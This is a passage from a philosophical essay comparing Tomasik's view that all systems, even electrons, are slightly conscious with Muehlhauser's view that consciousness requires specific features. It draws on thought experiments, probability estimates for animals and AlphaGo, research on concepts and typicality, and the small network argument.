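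Tomasik agrees that the table and the brain differ in an important way. When a person answers a question, the brain areas for hearing become active, then the networks that broadcast information, and then the areas for speech. The table would turn the question into text, search for that text and print the stored answer. He says the two behave differently if we count what happens inside a system as part of its behaviour. He still counts the table as conscious in its own shallower way.

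Tomasik says the table should have some vague form of consciousness because his general view implies it, and he doesn't offer the table as evidence that everything is conscious. Muehlhauser's reaction shows that he wouldn't care about the table, but this isn't strong evidence for the opposite view, since a person might fail to care about something whether it has no consciousness or very little.

Augustine Lee's example of a steering wheel illustrates how a part can contribute to something without having a share of it. A car needs a steering wheel, but the wheel does no driving by itself. Having all the parts isn't enough either, because a heap of them couldn't drive. Someone who holds the necessary-feature account can likewise say that memory, attention or self-monitoring might each be essential to consciousness without being a small amount of it.

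Tomasik replies that our moral concern decides how much consciousness we attribute to something. He also says that the operations we call consciousness are more varied and more fundamental than those we call driving, so he expects "consciousness" to have broader boundaries. He may well be right, but a broad concept can still exclude things. For example, "transport" is broader than "driving" because it covers rafts and camels, but it doesn't cover a steering wheel on a shelf.

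### The game character

Muehlhauser finds it harder to judge whether animals are conscious than whether programs are, because he can read a program's code but nobody knows in enough detail what animals' brains are doing. In an appendix to his report, he considers a program that keeps adding 1 to a variable called "my_pain" and prints the result. He doesn't care about this program at all, and thinks it experiences nothing. It would work the same way if he called the variable "my_pleasure" or "flibbertygibbets". Tomasik's complaining program, described earlier, isn't much more complicated, but Tomasik attributes an extremely tiny degree of pain to it.

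Muehlhauser then turns to *MESH: Hero*, a puzzle game in which the player moves a character called the Hero across a grid of tiles to an exit. When a bomb kills the Hero, the program replaces the character with a picture of the Hero beneath a gravestone, and Muehlhauser thinks nothing bad has happened. He is also not concerned about the Worm, an enemy that appears to have a goal because it moves one tile closer to the Hero each turn. He imagines adding features to the Hero one at a time and asks at each step whether it has become a moral patient.

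1. **Planning.** The Hero finds its own way to the exit by searching through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does. Muehlhauser thinks it isn't a moral patient.
2. **Limited sight.** The Hero knows only about objects in its line of sight, and explores until it has learned enough to find a route. He asks the question again but doesn't state an answer.
3. **Continuous movement.** Objects glide from tile to tile, and the Hero has a "skin" ten pixels deep that detects when something touches it. His answer is still no.
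4. **Nociceptors.** One in a hundred of the skin's pixels becomes a nociceptor, a sensor for harmful contact, and the Hero moves away from whatever touches it there. His answer remains no.
5. **A health meter.** The Hero starts with 1,000 points, loses one for each contact with its skin and five for each contact deeper inside, and dies at zero. He still says no.
6. **Signals to a brain.** Each nociceptor sends a signal that travels through the body to a block of pixels in the Hero's head, which then triggers the movement away. He doesn't think this Hero is conscious.

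For this exercise, Muehlhauser assumes that anything conscious is a moral patient, so when he says the Hero isn't a moral patient, he is also denying that it is conscious.

By the last step, the Hero seems to meet several of the criteria that the biologist Victoria Braithwaite used to argue that fish are conscious. It has nociceptors, sends their signals to a brain and keeps a crude record of its own condition. Muehlhauser objects that terms such as "nociception" and "mental representation" are too vague for us to work out which programs would qualify. He describes this objection as a more general form of an argument about tiny networks. He doesn't claim to have refuted Braithwaite, and he expects that she would also deny that the Hero is conscious.

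The exercise is better at exposing this vagueness than at showing that the Hero has no consciousness. Tomasik could say that each new feature adds a little consciousness, but too little for us to notice when we consult our feelings about the Hero. Muehlhauser's verdicts show only that six familiar-sounding features, in these simple forms, don't make him care, which leaves open whether the Hero has a trace of experience or none.

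When Muehlhauser continues the exercise in his head, he starts to worry in two situations. In one, the program becomes too complicated for him to follow. For example, the Hero might be controlled by a large neural network that learned the game from raw pixels over millions of attempts. Complexity alone wouldn't worry him, but he might begin to worry if the program also behaved in highly sophisticated ways that resembled conscious human behaviour. He would worry that he had missed something, which would raise his probability that the program is conscious without implying that it has a particular amount of consciousness.

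In the other situation, he can follow what the program is doing, and its workings seem to capture the details of his own experience. He imagined a very rough sketch of such a program and thought that being it might feel something like being him. He calls this speculative and gives it little weight. But the sketch comes closest to what the necessary-feature account needs, which is a description of processing that would make a system conscious and that simpler systems lack.

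### Adding features and requiring them together

Requiring several features together differs from letting each one add something. Suppose three features matter, and we score a system on each from 0 to 1. If each feature contributes separately, we can average the scores. If all three are necessary, we can multiply them, so a zero on any one makes the result zero. This scoring is invented for illustration, and neither man proposes a formula.

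| Scores on the three features | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system in the second row is strong on two features and lacks the third. It counts as moderately conscious if the features are averaged, but as not conscious if they are multiplied. The two approaches differ most in cases like this.

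The third row might describe something very simple that has a trace of every feature. Multiplying reduces its score to one in a billion, which is still above zero. So to give an electron zero consciousness, Muehlhauser needs more than a joint requirement. He also needs at least one required feature that an electron lacks completely.

Averaging feature scores doesn't guarantee that everything has some consciousness, since a system that scores zero on every feature has an average of zero. Tomasik avoids this result because he holds that every system fits every concept to some degree. He could apply his argument from thingspace to each feature. For example, "self-monitoring" is a concept, and an electron is only a finite distance from its typical case, so he could give the electron a tiny score for self-monitoring. He could then accept that all the features are necessary and still conclude that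 electrons are slightly conscious. Muehlhauser can get a zero by requiring the features together only if he rejects Tomasik's argument for at least one of them, as well as for consciousness itself.

Alternatively, he could set a cut-off and count any score below it as zero. Open Philanthropy's notes suggest that if Tomasik's scale of moral concern stopped at some very small amount, his judgements about particular systems might be close to Muehlhauser's. A cut-off is compatible with a fuzzy boundary because it needn't involve a sudden jump. For example, we could subtract 0.1 from every score and turn any negative result into zero. A feature's score would then fall smoothly to zero, and the system in the third row would have a total of exactly zero. We would still need a reason, based on what the feature does, for subtracting 0.1 and not 0.0001.

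Multiplication also leaves out part of Muehlhauser's view. The heap of car parts would score 1 for every part, so its product would be 1, even though it couldn't drive. To represent "interacting in the right way", we would need another score for how the features work together, and it too would have to be able to equal zero.

### The missing list and the probabilities

Muehlhauser told readers in 2017 that he didn't yet have a clear picture of everything that would have to work together before he could be even moderately confident that a program was conscious. But he was "pretty sure" that none of the programs in his report was conscious. The theories he found most promising involve some kind of self-modelling, in which a system represents its own states or activities. He gave very little weight to whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, though, because it isn't clear what that shows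 about how the animal models itself.

Muehlhauser's report also says he suspects that the processes that make our experiences seem indescribable, or impossible to explain physically, are an important part of what he cares about. If someone removed those processes from a person's brain, he thinks, all of that person's pain might be like his own twisted ankle before he noticed it. But he also suggests that if a brain understood its own workings much better than ours do, so that its experiences seemed less indescribable, those experiences might matter even more than ours. He holds both ideas tentatively, and they support different answers to whether the illusions are required.

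Without a list, he can't check which animal species qualify, so he instead gives probabilities for normal adult members of several species and for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

| | Probability of being conscious | Probability of having a kind of consciousness he would care about |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% |
| Common fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
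| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Cows | 75% | 80% |
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |
| Humans | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The first column uses the definition by example, which starts from human experience. Most figures in the second column are higher because he suspects he would also care about some states less like ours.

These numbers are probabilities, not degrees of consciousness. Muehlhauser said he would probably have given fruit flies less than 5% before his investigation, and had since formed more specific ideas about how flies might turn out to be conscious. One reader objected that talk of probabilities suggests an objective fact about whether a fly is conscious, which a type-A physicalist shouldn't accept. Muehlhauser answered that he can talk about the probability that a city has a mountain in it, even though "mountain" is an interpretation we place on the world.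 We can be unsure whether the ground has the sort of shape we would call a mountain, and unsure in the same way about what happens in a fly's brain.

He arrived at the figures by intuition, then tried to work out what had influenced him and identified four factors: how long ago a species and humans last shared an ancestor, how similar its brain is to ours, how sophisticated its behaviour seems and how many neurons it has. He had hoped to find a good place to draw a line, perhaps between animals with and without a cortex, but he found none, so his probabilities fall gradually from species to species. Consciousness could still be entirely absent from some of these animals, because uncertainty about where a sharp boundary lies can also make probabilities fall gradually.

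Tomasik suggests using the number of neurons as a rough guide to how conscious an animal is, whereas Muehlhauser uses it as evidence of whether the animal's brain does the right kind of processing at all. He finds it hard to imagine how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* could do this, but easier to imagine for a crab with about 100,000. He struggles to justify a probability of consciousness below 5% for any animal with at least a hundred times as many neurons as the worm. He also struggles to justify one above 95% for any species other than our own, because even a chimpanzee's brain might lack the right organisation.

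Muehlhauser suspects that crabs and flies, if they are conscious, might matter several orders of magnitude less than most mammals, though he calls this a hunch.

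## Does being somewhat similar to conscious things mean being somewhat conscious?

Muehlhauser can grant Tomasik's premise that an electron is only a finite distance from the typical conscious system. Any two physical things have something in common, if only a position in space. But he rejects the inference that something a little like conscious things must be a little conscious.

Tomasik's wording varies on this point. In his essay on flavours of computation, he attributes "nonzero consciousness" to all systems. On the website Reducing Suffering, he says only that we can plausibly see anything as "resembling consciousness to at least a tiny degree". Muehlhauser could accept the claim about resemblance without accepting the one about consciousness. A waxwork resembles a person quite closely, but most people would say it isn't a person at all.

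### Furniture and sea slugs

Muehlhauser tests the step on concepts unrelated to the mind. Furniture is a good choice because the concept has fuzzy borders. Laurence and Margolis (1999) discuss carpets as a borderline case in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, a review of theories of concepts. People buy carpets in furniture shops and install them along with sofas and chairs, but it feels slightly wrong either to call them furniture or to say they aren't. This uncertainty is no reason to doubt Muehlhauser's claim that an electron isn't furniture at all.

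Muehlhauser's other example, in Open Philanthropy's notes, is someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine, with its massive shapes and bare concrete. It would be odd to tell her that sea slugs are contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine "at least a little bit", and that she ought therefore to feel some affection for them. Muehlhauser objects to this both as a way of using words and as a way of deciding what to care about. His moral intuitions work like his intuitions about other subjects, so he doesn't extend his concern for conscious beings to electrons just because a model places both in the same space.

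The sea slug example is a less fair test than the furniture example, because the long phrase combines several conditions that a thing must meet together. A sea slug living in Ukrainian waters today meets two of them but is not a building at all. Tomasik denies that "conscious" has such conditions. "Furniture" is closer to "conscious" because it is a single word without an agreed definition.

Muehlhauser objects that Tomasik's view makes panpsychism an uninformative special case of "pan-everythingism about everything". The reasoning that implies an electron is slightly conscious also implies that it is slightly a piece of furniture, a sea slug and a trombone. If everything has every property to some degree, saying that electrons have some consciousness tells us nothing specific about electrons or consciousness.

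Tomasik accepts this, since he means his argument as a general principle about concepts. He can also point out that the amounts are still informative, since a human fits the concept of consciousness far better than an electron does. But the charge makes his conclusion less dramatic. If his argument is the only reason to believe that electrons are slightly conscious, that claim is no more surprising than the claim that they are slightly trombones, although people usually take it as a surprising claim about electrons.

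The general principle also seems too broad. Tomasik makes a possible exception only for concepts that match strict divisions in fundamental physics. Laurence and Margolis mention the concept of objects that weigh more than a gram, which has no typical example because such objects are so varied. Without a typical example, there is no centroid to measure from. An electron doesn't weigh more than a gram to any degree, even though one gram is not a dividing line in fundamental physics. Some everyday concepts therefore don't apply to some things at all, and Tomasik needs a reason to think that consciousness isn't one of these concepts.

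He replies to the furniture example that in ordinary communication we describe a thing using only the nearest concept, or one about as near. An electron is much nearer to the centroid of "electron" than to that of "furniture", so nobody would call it furniture even if it fit that concept slightly. He thinks such slight fit matters mainly for an agent that is trying to maximise something and must weigh enormous numbers of things.

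This explains why we don't mention low degrees of fit, but not why we deny them. It would be unhelpful to point at a whale and say "That's an object", because "whale" is a much closer description. But if you ask people whether a whale is an object, they will say yes. If you ask them whether an electron is furniture, most will say no, and they probably wouldn't take "slightly, but it's not worth mentioning" seriously.

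The reply is also a concession, because if ordinary speakers describe each thing by its nearest concept, then an electron isn't conscious in the ordinary sense of the word. Tomasik's claim therefore has to be about fit, and he still has to show that fit never reaches zero.

### Turning distance into fit

Distance and fit are different quantities, so Tomasik needs a rule for converting one into the other. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose again that three features matter to consciousness, each scored from 0 to 1. A human, the typical case, scores (1, 1, 1), an insect scores (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and an electron scores (0, 0, 0).

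We find a system's distance from the human by squaring its gap on each feature, adding the squares and taking the square root. The insect's gaps are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, so its distance is √(0.49 + 0.16 + 0.81), or about 1.21. The electron's distance is √3, or about 1.73. In the table, we apply three rules to these distances, written as *d*.

| | Human | Insect | Electron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the typical case | 0 | 1.21 | 1.73 |
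| Fit by the inverse rule, 1/(1 + *d*) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Fit by the exponential rule, exp(−5.32*d*) | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |
| Fit by the cut-off rule, 1 − *d*/1.5, with zero as the minimum | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |

The inverse rule most closely matches Tomasik's description of fit as the inverse of distance. Adding 1 to the distance keeps the human's fit from being infinite. In the exponential rule, the number 5.32 gives the electron a fit of 0.01%, the illustrative figure in Open Philanthropy's notes. Under the cut-off rule, fit falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a distance of 1.5.

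None of the three rules gives a system a higher fit than another system that is closer to the human. All three use the same finite distances, yet the electron gets more than a third of the human's fit, a ten-thousandth of it, or none, depending on the rule. So a finite distance doesn't by itself determine whether fit is zero. Tomasik gets a fit above zero because he uses a rule that never reaches zero, and Muehlhauser disputes the use of such a rule.

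Tomasik also can't simply define fit as inverse distance. With these scores, that rule gives the electron a fit of 37%, thousands of times the figure in the notes. Multiplying every distance by about 5,773 would lower the electron's fit to 0.01%, but it would also lower the insect's to 0.014%. Tomasik cares much more about insects than about bacteria because insects are so much more complex, so he would presumably want a bigger gap between an insect and an electron. The exponential rule gives the insect about 16 times the electron's fit, but if Tomasik can choose that rule because he likes its results, Muehlhauser can choose a rule the same way.

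The cut-off rule has problems too, since the example includes no reason for setting the cut-off at 1.5. If we dropped one of the three features, the electron's distance would be √2, or about 1.41, and its fit would be 0.06. Putting the feature back would make its fit zero again. We can learn little about electrons from this zero, because it depends on how many features we happened to list.

We could avoid choosing a cut-off by dividing each distance by the greatest possible distance. The electron is in the corner of the space furthest from the human, so the rule 1 − *d*/√3 gives it a fit of zero and the insect a fit of 0.30. But the electron's fit is zero only if it scores zero on every feature, and Tomasik could say that it has a trace of each.

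### Which similarities count

The distances also depend on which features we choose to measure. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that we learn very little from being told that two things are similar unless we are also told in what respect. At an airport, a bystander might group suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination, without any of them being mistaken.

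It might seem that we could avoid choosing by counting every property that two things share. Goodman argued that this doesn't work, and the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a closely related result known as the ugly duckling theorem. Suppose that we treat a property as the class of things that have it, and that the world contains only a human, an insect and an electron. There are eight possible classes:

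- the empty class,
- three classes with one member each,
- three classes with two members each,
- the class of all three things.

A human, an insect and an electron can be grouped into eight classes, counting the empty one. The human and the insect share two of these, the class that contains only them and the class that contains all three. Each of the other pairs also shares two. In a world of *n* things there are 2ⁿ classes, and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them. So if each class counts as a property and every property counts equally, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another, and an electron is as similar to a human as an insect is.

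Neither Muehlhauser nor Tomasik thinks so. To avoid this result, they have to give some properties more weight than others, and similarity alone doesn't determine which ones. Tomasik gives an atom a tiny degree of tableness partly because atoms and tables both have mass, but this works only if having mass counts towards being a table. Likewise, an electron has a trace of consciousness only if some property it shares with us counts towards being conscious. If we give weight to learning and self-monitoring, and none to mass or location, the electron may have no properties that count. Tomasik agrees that we choose the weights, so he can't object that this choice gets the facts wrong.

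Psychologists who measure similarity face the same choices. Laurence and Margolis describe Amos Tversky's measure, which is perhaps the most widely used. In its simplest form, it takes the number of features two things share and subtracts the number that only one of them has. Their example uses six features of a typical bird: it flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. A robin has all six and scores 6. A chicken only lays eggs, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4. Something with none of the features would score −6. A thing can therefore have a finite score on this measure without having any positive similarity to a bird.

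The example also shows how much the result depends on which features are listed. A rainbow trout lays eggs and eats insects, so it scores 2 − 4 = −2, which makes it more birdlike than a chicken. We could correct this with better features or different weights, but we would know which corrections to make only because we already know that chickens are birds and trout aren't. We don't have that kind of knowledge in disputed cases of consciousness.

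### Good examples and full members

Psychological research supports the idea that a concept has a typical case. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch found that people readily rate how good an example of a category something is. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), they gave apples 1.3 as a fruit, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. These ratings don't necessarily mean that an olive is less of a fruit than an apple, or that some things are only very slightly fruit. The graded-fit account needs consciousness to come in degrees like these, with some things only very slightly conscious.

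In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested whether people also give graded ratings for concepts that have exact definitions. They used four everyday categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that they took to be well defined (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). In the first of three experiments, people rated examples of each category, and their ratings were graded for all eight. They rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34, for instance. In the second experiment, people were faster to confirm that something belonged to a category when it was a better example, again for both kinds of category.

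In the third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues asked new volunteers whether membership in each category was a matter of degree, then had the same people rate the examples. According to Laurence and Margolis, all the volunteers said that being an even number is all-or-nothing, and many said the same about being a fruit. They still tended to rate 8 above 34 as an example of an even number.

People can believe that 34 is completely even and still consider it a poor example of an even number, so differences in typicality don't show that membership in a category comes in degrees. Laurence and Margolis suggest that typicality ratings may reflect how many of the usual signs of a category a thing has. A robin has more of the usual signs of being a bird than an ostrich does, but this needn't make it more of a bird.

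Later research complicates this result, because some people may really think of evenness as graded. According to *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), a sizeable minority of people believe that 400 is more even than 798, and some classify 798 as odd. People make such mistakes even when they can state the full definition. *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account* (Heubner, Cipora and Soltanlou, 2018) tests whether the mind represents some numbers as more odd or more even than others. People who think 798 is less even than 400 are wrong about the numbers, since both are exactly divisible by two. Thinking of a property as graded doesn't show that the property has degrees.

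Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, is more sympathetic to the idea that similarity decides membership. He argues that typicality and membership both depend on similarity, but in different ways. For example, the lowest notes on a piano are clearly not high. As the notes rise through the middle of the keyboard, people become more willing to call them high, and beyond some point everyone does. Pitch rises along the whole keyboard, but membership in the category "high note" stays at zero, then climbs to one and stays there.

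Hampton gives a formula that behaves like this. *S* is a thing's similarity to the typical case, and *L* and *H* are the lower and upper limits of the borderline region. Membership is 0 below *L* and 1 above *H*. In the lower half of the region it is 2[(*S* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*)]², and in the upper half it is 1 − 2[(*H* − *S*)/(*H* − *L*)]². The curve rises from zero without a jump. Hampton adds that in practice neither limit has a precise value.

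Hampton's formula lets us accept Tomasik's measure of similarity but reject his conclusion. Suppose the inverse rule in the table measures similarity, giving the insect 0.45 and the electron 0.37. With limits of 0.4 and 0.9, the formula gives the insect a membership of about 0.02 and the electron exactly zero. These limits are arbitrary, but the example shows that an electron could be somewhat similar to conscious things without being at all conscious.

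The experimental evidence doesn't show that membership in a category is ever exactly zero. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), 30 Princeton undergraduates decided whether various things belonged to particular categories, and another 24 rated how typical the things were. The students consistently denied that a cucumber is furniture but wavered over bookends. Hampton plotted such decisions against the typicality ratings for 482 items in 17 categories and found that an S-shaped curve fit them very well. That curve approaches zero without ever reaching it. We can't tell from yes-or-no answers whether a cucumber is furniture to a very small degree or not at all.

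If being a physical object is part of what makes something typical furniture, a mountain is more typical furniture than the smell of roses is. Without an exact zero, the mountain would then have to be furniture to some infinitesimal degree. Hampton thinks people would surely object to this, so he prefers an exact zero and concludes that mountains are "furniture to degree zero". Muehlhauser has the same intuition about the electron. Hampton reached his while working on concepts in general and not on consciousness, which gives Muehlhauser some support, but it is still an intuition.

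### If consciousness has no definition

The best reply for the graded-fit side is that "conscious", unlike "odd number", has no definition that determines what it applies to regardless of what the typical cases are like. It wouldn't be unusual in this respect, since Laurence and Margolis report that few concepts, if any, have known definitions. And if type-A physicalism is true, a defender of graded fit can ask what else, besides similarity to the clear cases, could make a system conscious.

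This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the experiments with numbers show that consciousness is all-or-nothing, but it doesn't show that every system has some consciousness. Furniture has no agreed definition either, and Hampton's formula uses only similarity, yet it gives some things a membership of zero. If similarity decides whether a system is conscious, we still need to know how much similarity is enough.

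A concept can also have a vague definition. Laurence and Margolis give the example of a black cat, which is defined as a cat that is black. Some cats are neither clearly black nor clearly not black, so the definition is vague, but no vaguer than the concept itself. Consciousness may likewise have a vague definition even though it lacks a sharp one.

Tomasik could still argue that any cut-off is arbitrary. But a rule without a cut-off also needs an arbitrary number, which sets how steeply fit falls. The exponential rule in the table uses 5.32 only because that number reproduces the figure of 0.01%. If we used 1 instead, the electron's fit would be about 18%, nearly 1,800 times as high. The argument from thingspace gives us no reason to choose one number over another.

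## Can a list of required features rule out very simple systems?

The necessary-feature account implies that an electron has no consciousness at all only if consciousness requires at least one feature that electrons completely lack. Neuroscientists have suggested many candidates, such as feedback between neurons, synchronised firing and attention. But most of these also occur in systems so small that few people would call them conscious.

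### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, looked for very small networks of neurons that would satisfy various theories of consciousness. None of their examples needed more than nine neurons.

| Feature | Small network that has it | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence (signals travelling in loops) | Two neurons, each connected to the other | 2 |
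| A loop of perception and action | A thermostat, with one neuron as the sensor and one as the switch | 2 |
| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons | 3 |
| Resonant states, which allow learning and working memory | Three competing neurons, three input neurons and one control neuron | 7 |
| Complexity | Three loosely connected clusters of three neurons | 9 |

The last row uses a measure on which a group of neurons is complex if it is only loosely connected to the rest of the network and has many possible internal states. Herzog and colleagues give each neuron 2ᵖ states, which we can write as *p* binary digits. The three neurons in a cluster set each digit by majority vote, taking 100 milliseconds for the first digit, 50 for the second, and half as long again for each one after that. The votes take 200(1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds in total, so the neurons can set any number of digits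 in under 200 milliseconds. Real neurons take about a millisecond to fire, so they couldn't complete the eighth vote, which would last only 0.8 milliseconds, but seven digits are enough for 128 states.

Adding further requirements doesn't help much. A network can have a simple form of attention if a second small group of neurons sends it one extra input. Requiring cognition wouldn't rule out a pocket calculator, which is better than most people at finding the square root of 2. Requiring a minimum size doesn't help either, because ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three in a row.

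Herzog and colleagues think features such as recurrence may be necessary for consciousness but aren't sufficient. They conclude that the theories are incomplete, not that tiny networks are conscious. Muehlhauser can agree, because he claims only that a system without the required features has no consciousness. Two connected neurons may have recurrence but lack something else that consciousness requires. But the argument makes it harder for him to say what that is.

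We could instead accept that small networks have a very faint consciousness. Herzog and colleagues attribute this view to Victor Lamme, who developed the theory that consciousness depends on recurrence. Tomasik's view is similar. We can't use the small network argument to decide which response is right, because its only evidence that two neurons aren't conscious is that we don't want to say they are.

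### Precise theories and vague ones

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) argue in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* that every theory should answer the small network argument, and they examine 13 theories using this and three other tests. If a theory implies that small networks aren't conscious, it should explain what they lack. If it implies that they are, it should specify exactly which systems are conscious. Experiments can't help with that, because researchers usually compare cases in which people report seeing something with cases in which they don't, and a pair of neurons can't report anything.

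Global workspace theory shows how hard it is to rule out very simple systems. Two neurons connected to a small central group that sends their signals back out already have the structure of a workspace. Doerig and colleagues add that the immune system could count as broadcasting information. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious if the mind represents itself as being in that state. If a higher-order thought is just a second stage of processing that takes the first as its input, these theories imply that any two-stage computer program is conscious. If it is a thought in the ordinary human sense, they don't specify what would count as one in an octopus.

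Doerig and colleagues think this problem is widespread. A precise theory tends to apply to tiny systems, while it is usually unclear which systems a vague one applies to. Muehlhauser's account is vague in this way because he has no list of the required features.

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2025) calls the same difficulty the "Problem of Minimal Instantiation". A machine that reads the contents of its own memory arguably represents its own processing, so a simple higher-order theory might imply that most computers are conscious. He suggests that a theorist could avoid this conclusion by saying that the machine doesn't represent itself in the right way, that what it represents isn't the right kind of state, or that consciousness also requires something else.

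Some theories have stricter requirements. According to Schwitzgebel, Axel Cleeremans thinks a system becomes conscious by learning to model the hidden states of agents, including itself, so that it can predict the results of its own actions. No network of nine neurons does this, but most animals probably don't either. Muehlhauser thinks it more likely than not that rainbow trout are conscious, so this requirement would be too strict for him.

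Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose something in between. They suggest that consciousness goes with open-ended learning, such as a rat learning a maze or an octopus learning to unscrew a jar. The roundworm *C. elegans* can learn only a limited range of associations, and it is hard to see how two neurons could learn in an open-ended way. But many or all insects and crustaceans seem able to, whereas Muehlhauser thinks that fruit flies and crabs are probably not conscious. Ginsburg and Jablonka also allow that animals with more limited learning might be conscious, so they don't claim that open-ended learning is strictly necessary.

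### From neurons to electrons

A pair of neurons is still far more complicated than an electron. Michael St. Jules, who writes about the moral weight of animals, asks why an electron and its position shouldn't count in the same way as a neuron and its activity. He says he isn't an expert and based his argument on a week or two of research. He tries to show that the features in physical theories of consciousness don't exclude panpsychism, and he considers four of them.

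The first is information integration. St. Jules counts something as integrating information if it depends separately on what happens in at least two other places. An electron's position qualifies because many other particles affect it. But the water level in a bucket under two dripping pipes also qualifies, and few theorists would accept such a weak definition. St. Jules later acknowledged that integrated information theory requires the parts of a system to affect each other, so one-way influence isn't enough.

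St. Jules also argues that every recurrent process is really a feedforward one, in which signals only travel forwards. Suppose neuron A makes neuron B fire, B makes A fire again, and A makes B fire again. If we label each firing separately, we get the sequence A₁ → B₁ → A₂ → B₂, which contains no loop. He infers that a loop that runs many times differs only in degree from a very short chain.

The weak step is the claim that the loop disappears when we label the firings separately. If we plot a runner's position against time, the line never returns to where it started, but the runner may still be running round a track. Similarly, A₁ and A₂ are the same neuron at different times. St. Jules considers this reply but thinks it is unlikely, though not extremely unlikely, that using the same neuron again matters.

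He also cites the mathematical result that a feedforward network can approximate the inputs and outputs of any recurrent one. Doerig and colleagues use this result to argue that experiments can't test theories that say consciousness requires recurrence, because the two networks would behave identically. But the result doesn't show that the same thing happens inside both networks, which matters to Muehlhauser and Tomasik. Even if recurrence turned out to be unimportant, we could conclude that consciousness requires something else, rather than that feedforward systems are conscious.

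Tomasik suggested a simpler argument to St. Jules, that recurrence is everywhere because an electron affects a neighbouring electron, which then affects the first one. This is true if recurrence means only mutual influence. But in Lamme's theory, the loops in the visual system combine information about what a person is looking at, and two electrons that repel each other don't do anything obviously similar.

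St. Jules distinguishes two kinds of attention. He thinks that when a stimulus attracts attention by itself, this is just information integration, and that when a brain directs its own attention, this is recurrence on a "global" scale, where what counts as global depends on the system. Signals that reach only three neurons are global in a network of three. This account leaves out selection, which is central to attention. A person who concentrates on one voice at a party processes that voice more thoroughly and the others less. Nearby particles affect an electron more than distant ones do, but the electron doesn't control which of them affect it most.

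The last feature is higher-order processing. St. Jules argues that if one thing causes another, the effect nearly always carries some information about its cause, and so "predicts" it slightly better than chance. He sees no clear point at which a prediction becomes accurate enough to count, so he expects predictions almost everywhere. But carrying information about something is different from representing it. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but it doesn't represent the rain, and it can't be mistaken about the weather if it's wet because someone washed a car. Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own states, and St. Jules hasn't shown that electrons represent anything.

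Even if all four arguments worked, they wouldn't quite support Tomasik's conclusion, because they depend on an electron's interactions with other things. St. Jules guesses that a completely isolated electron might not be conscious, though he adds that such isolation is rare and may be impossible. On the graded-fit account, an isolated electron still has some consciousness because it is still a point in thingspace.

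In October 2022, St. Jules added a note saying he thought he had overextended some of the theories. He wrote that global workspace theory is better understood as describing what happens in human brains when people are conscious than as explaining what makes anything conscious. He also thought he might have misinterpreted theories in most of his discussion of higher-order processing.

Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about Lamme's theory, which draws mainly on studies of human and monkey vision. Perhaps recurrence produces consciousness only when there is enough of it, it is of the right type, and the rest of the brain provides conditions we take for granted. If so, the theory leaves open whether two neurons are conscious. Likewise, a theory that applies only to human brains can't be used to decide whether electrons have a little consciousness or none.

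### A table made of five pieces of wood

Tomasik raised the fallacy of division as an objection to St. Jules's argument. This fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. Even if a recurrent process is conscious and consists of feedforward steps, it doesn't follow that each step is conscious.

His example is a table made of a flat top resting on four legs, without nails or glue. Tomasik wasn't sure whether the table differs from one of its pieces in degree or in kind, but he thought many people would say in kind. St. Jules replied that there is no good place to draw a line, so he considers it a difference in degree. He suspects that people either have no precise definition of a table or would change their definition to exclude this one, perhaps by requiring the legs to be attached.

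Tomasik also pointed out that a single piece of wood has many of a table's properties. We can put things on it, eat from it, move it around the house and knock on it. Muehlhauser could accept all this and still deny that the piece of wood is a table to any degree.

The fallacy of division applies when St. Jules breaks a loop down into steps, but not when he and Tomasik say that electrons themselves take part in loops. If consciousness required only mutual influence, two electrons would meet that requirement themselves, and no one would need to infer anything about them from a larger whole.

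Another reader of St. Jules's argument compared it to saying that computers consist of logic gates, so everything is a computer. St. Jules largely accepted the comparison, because he thinks simple processes are so common that they will often happen to be arranged in the right way, just as computers would be everywhere if logic gates were. But the more complicated the required arrangement is, the less likely it is to occur by chance, just as a field full of loose bricks might well contain one brick lying on top of two others but probably not a house.

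St. Jules grants that combinations of features are harder to find than single features. He imagines a system in which information passes from the senses to attention, then to working memory, a model of the self and finally some output. He considers requirements like this a more promising way to exclude simple systems. But he suspects that the pattern would have to be unjustifiably complicated to be rare, and worries that we would be fitting our theory too closely to human brains.

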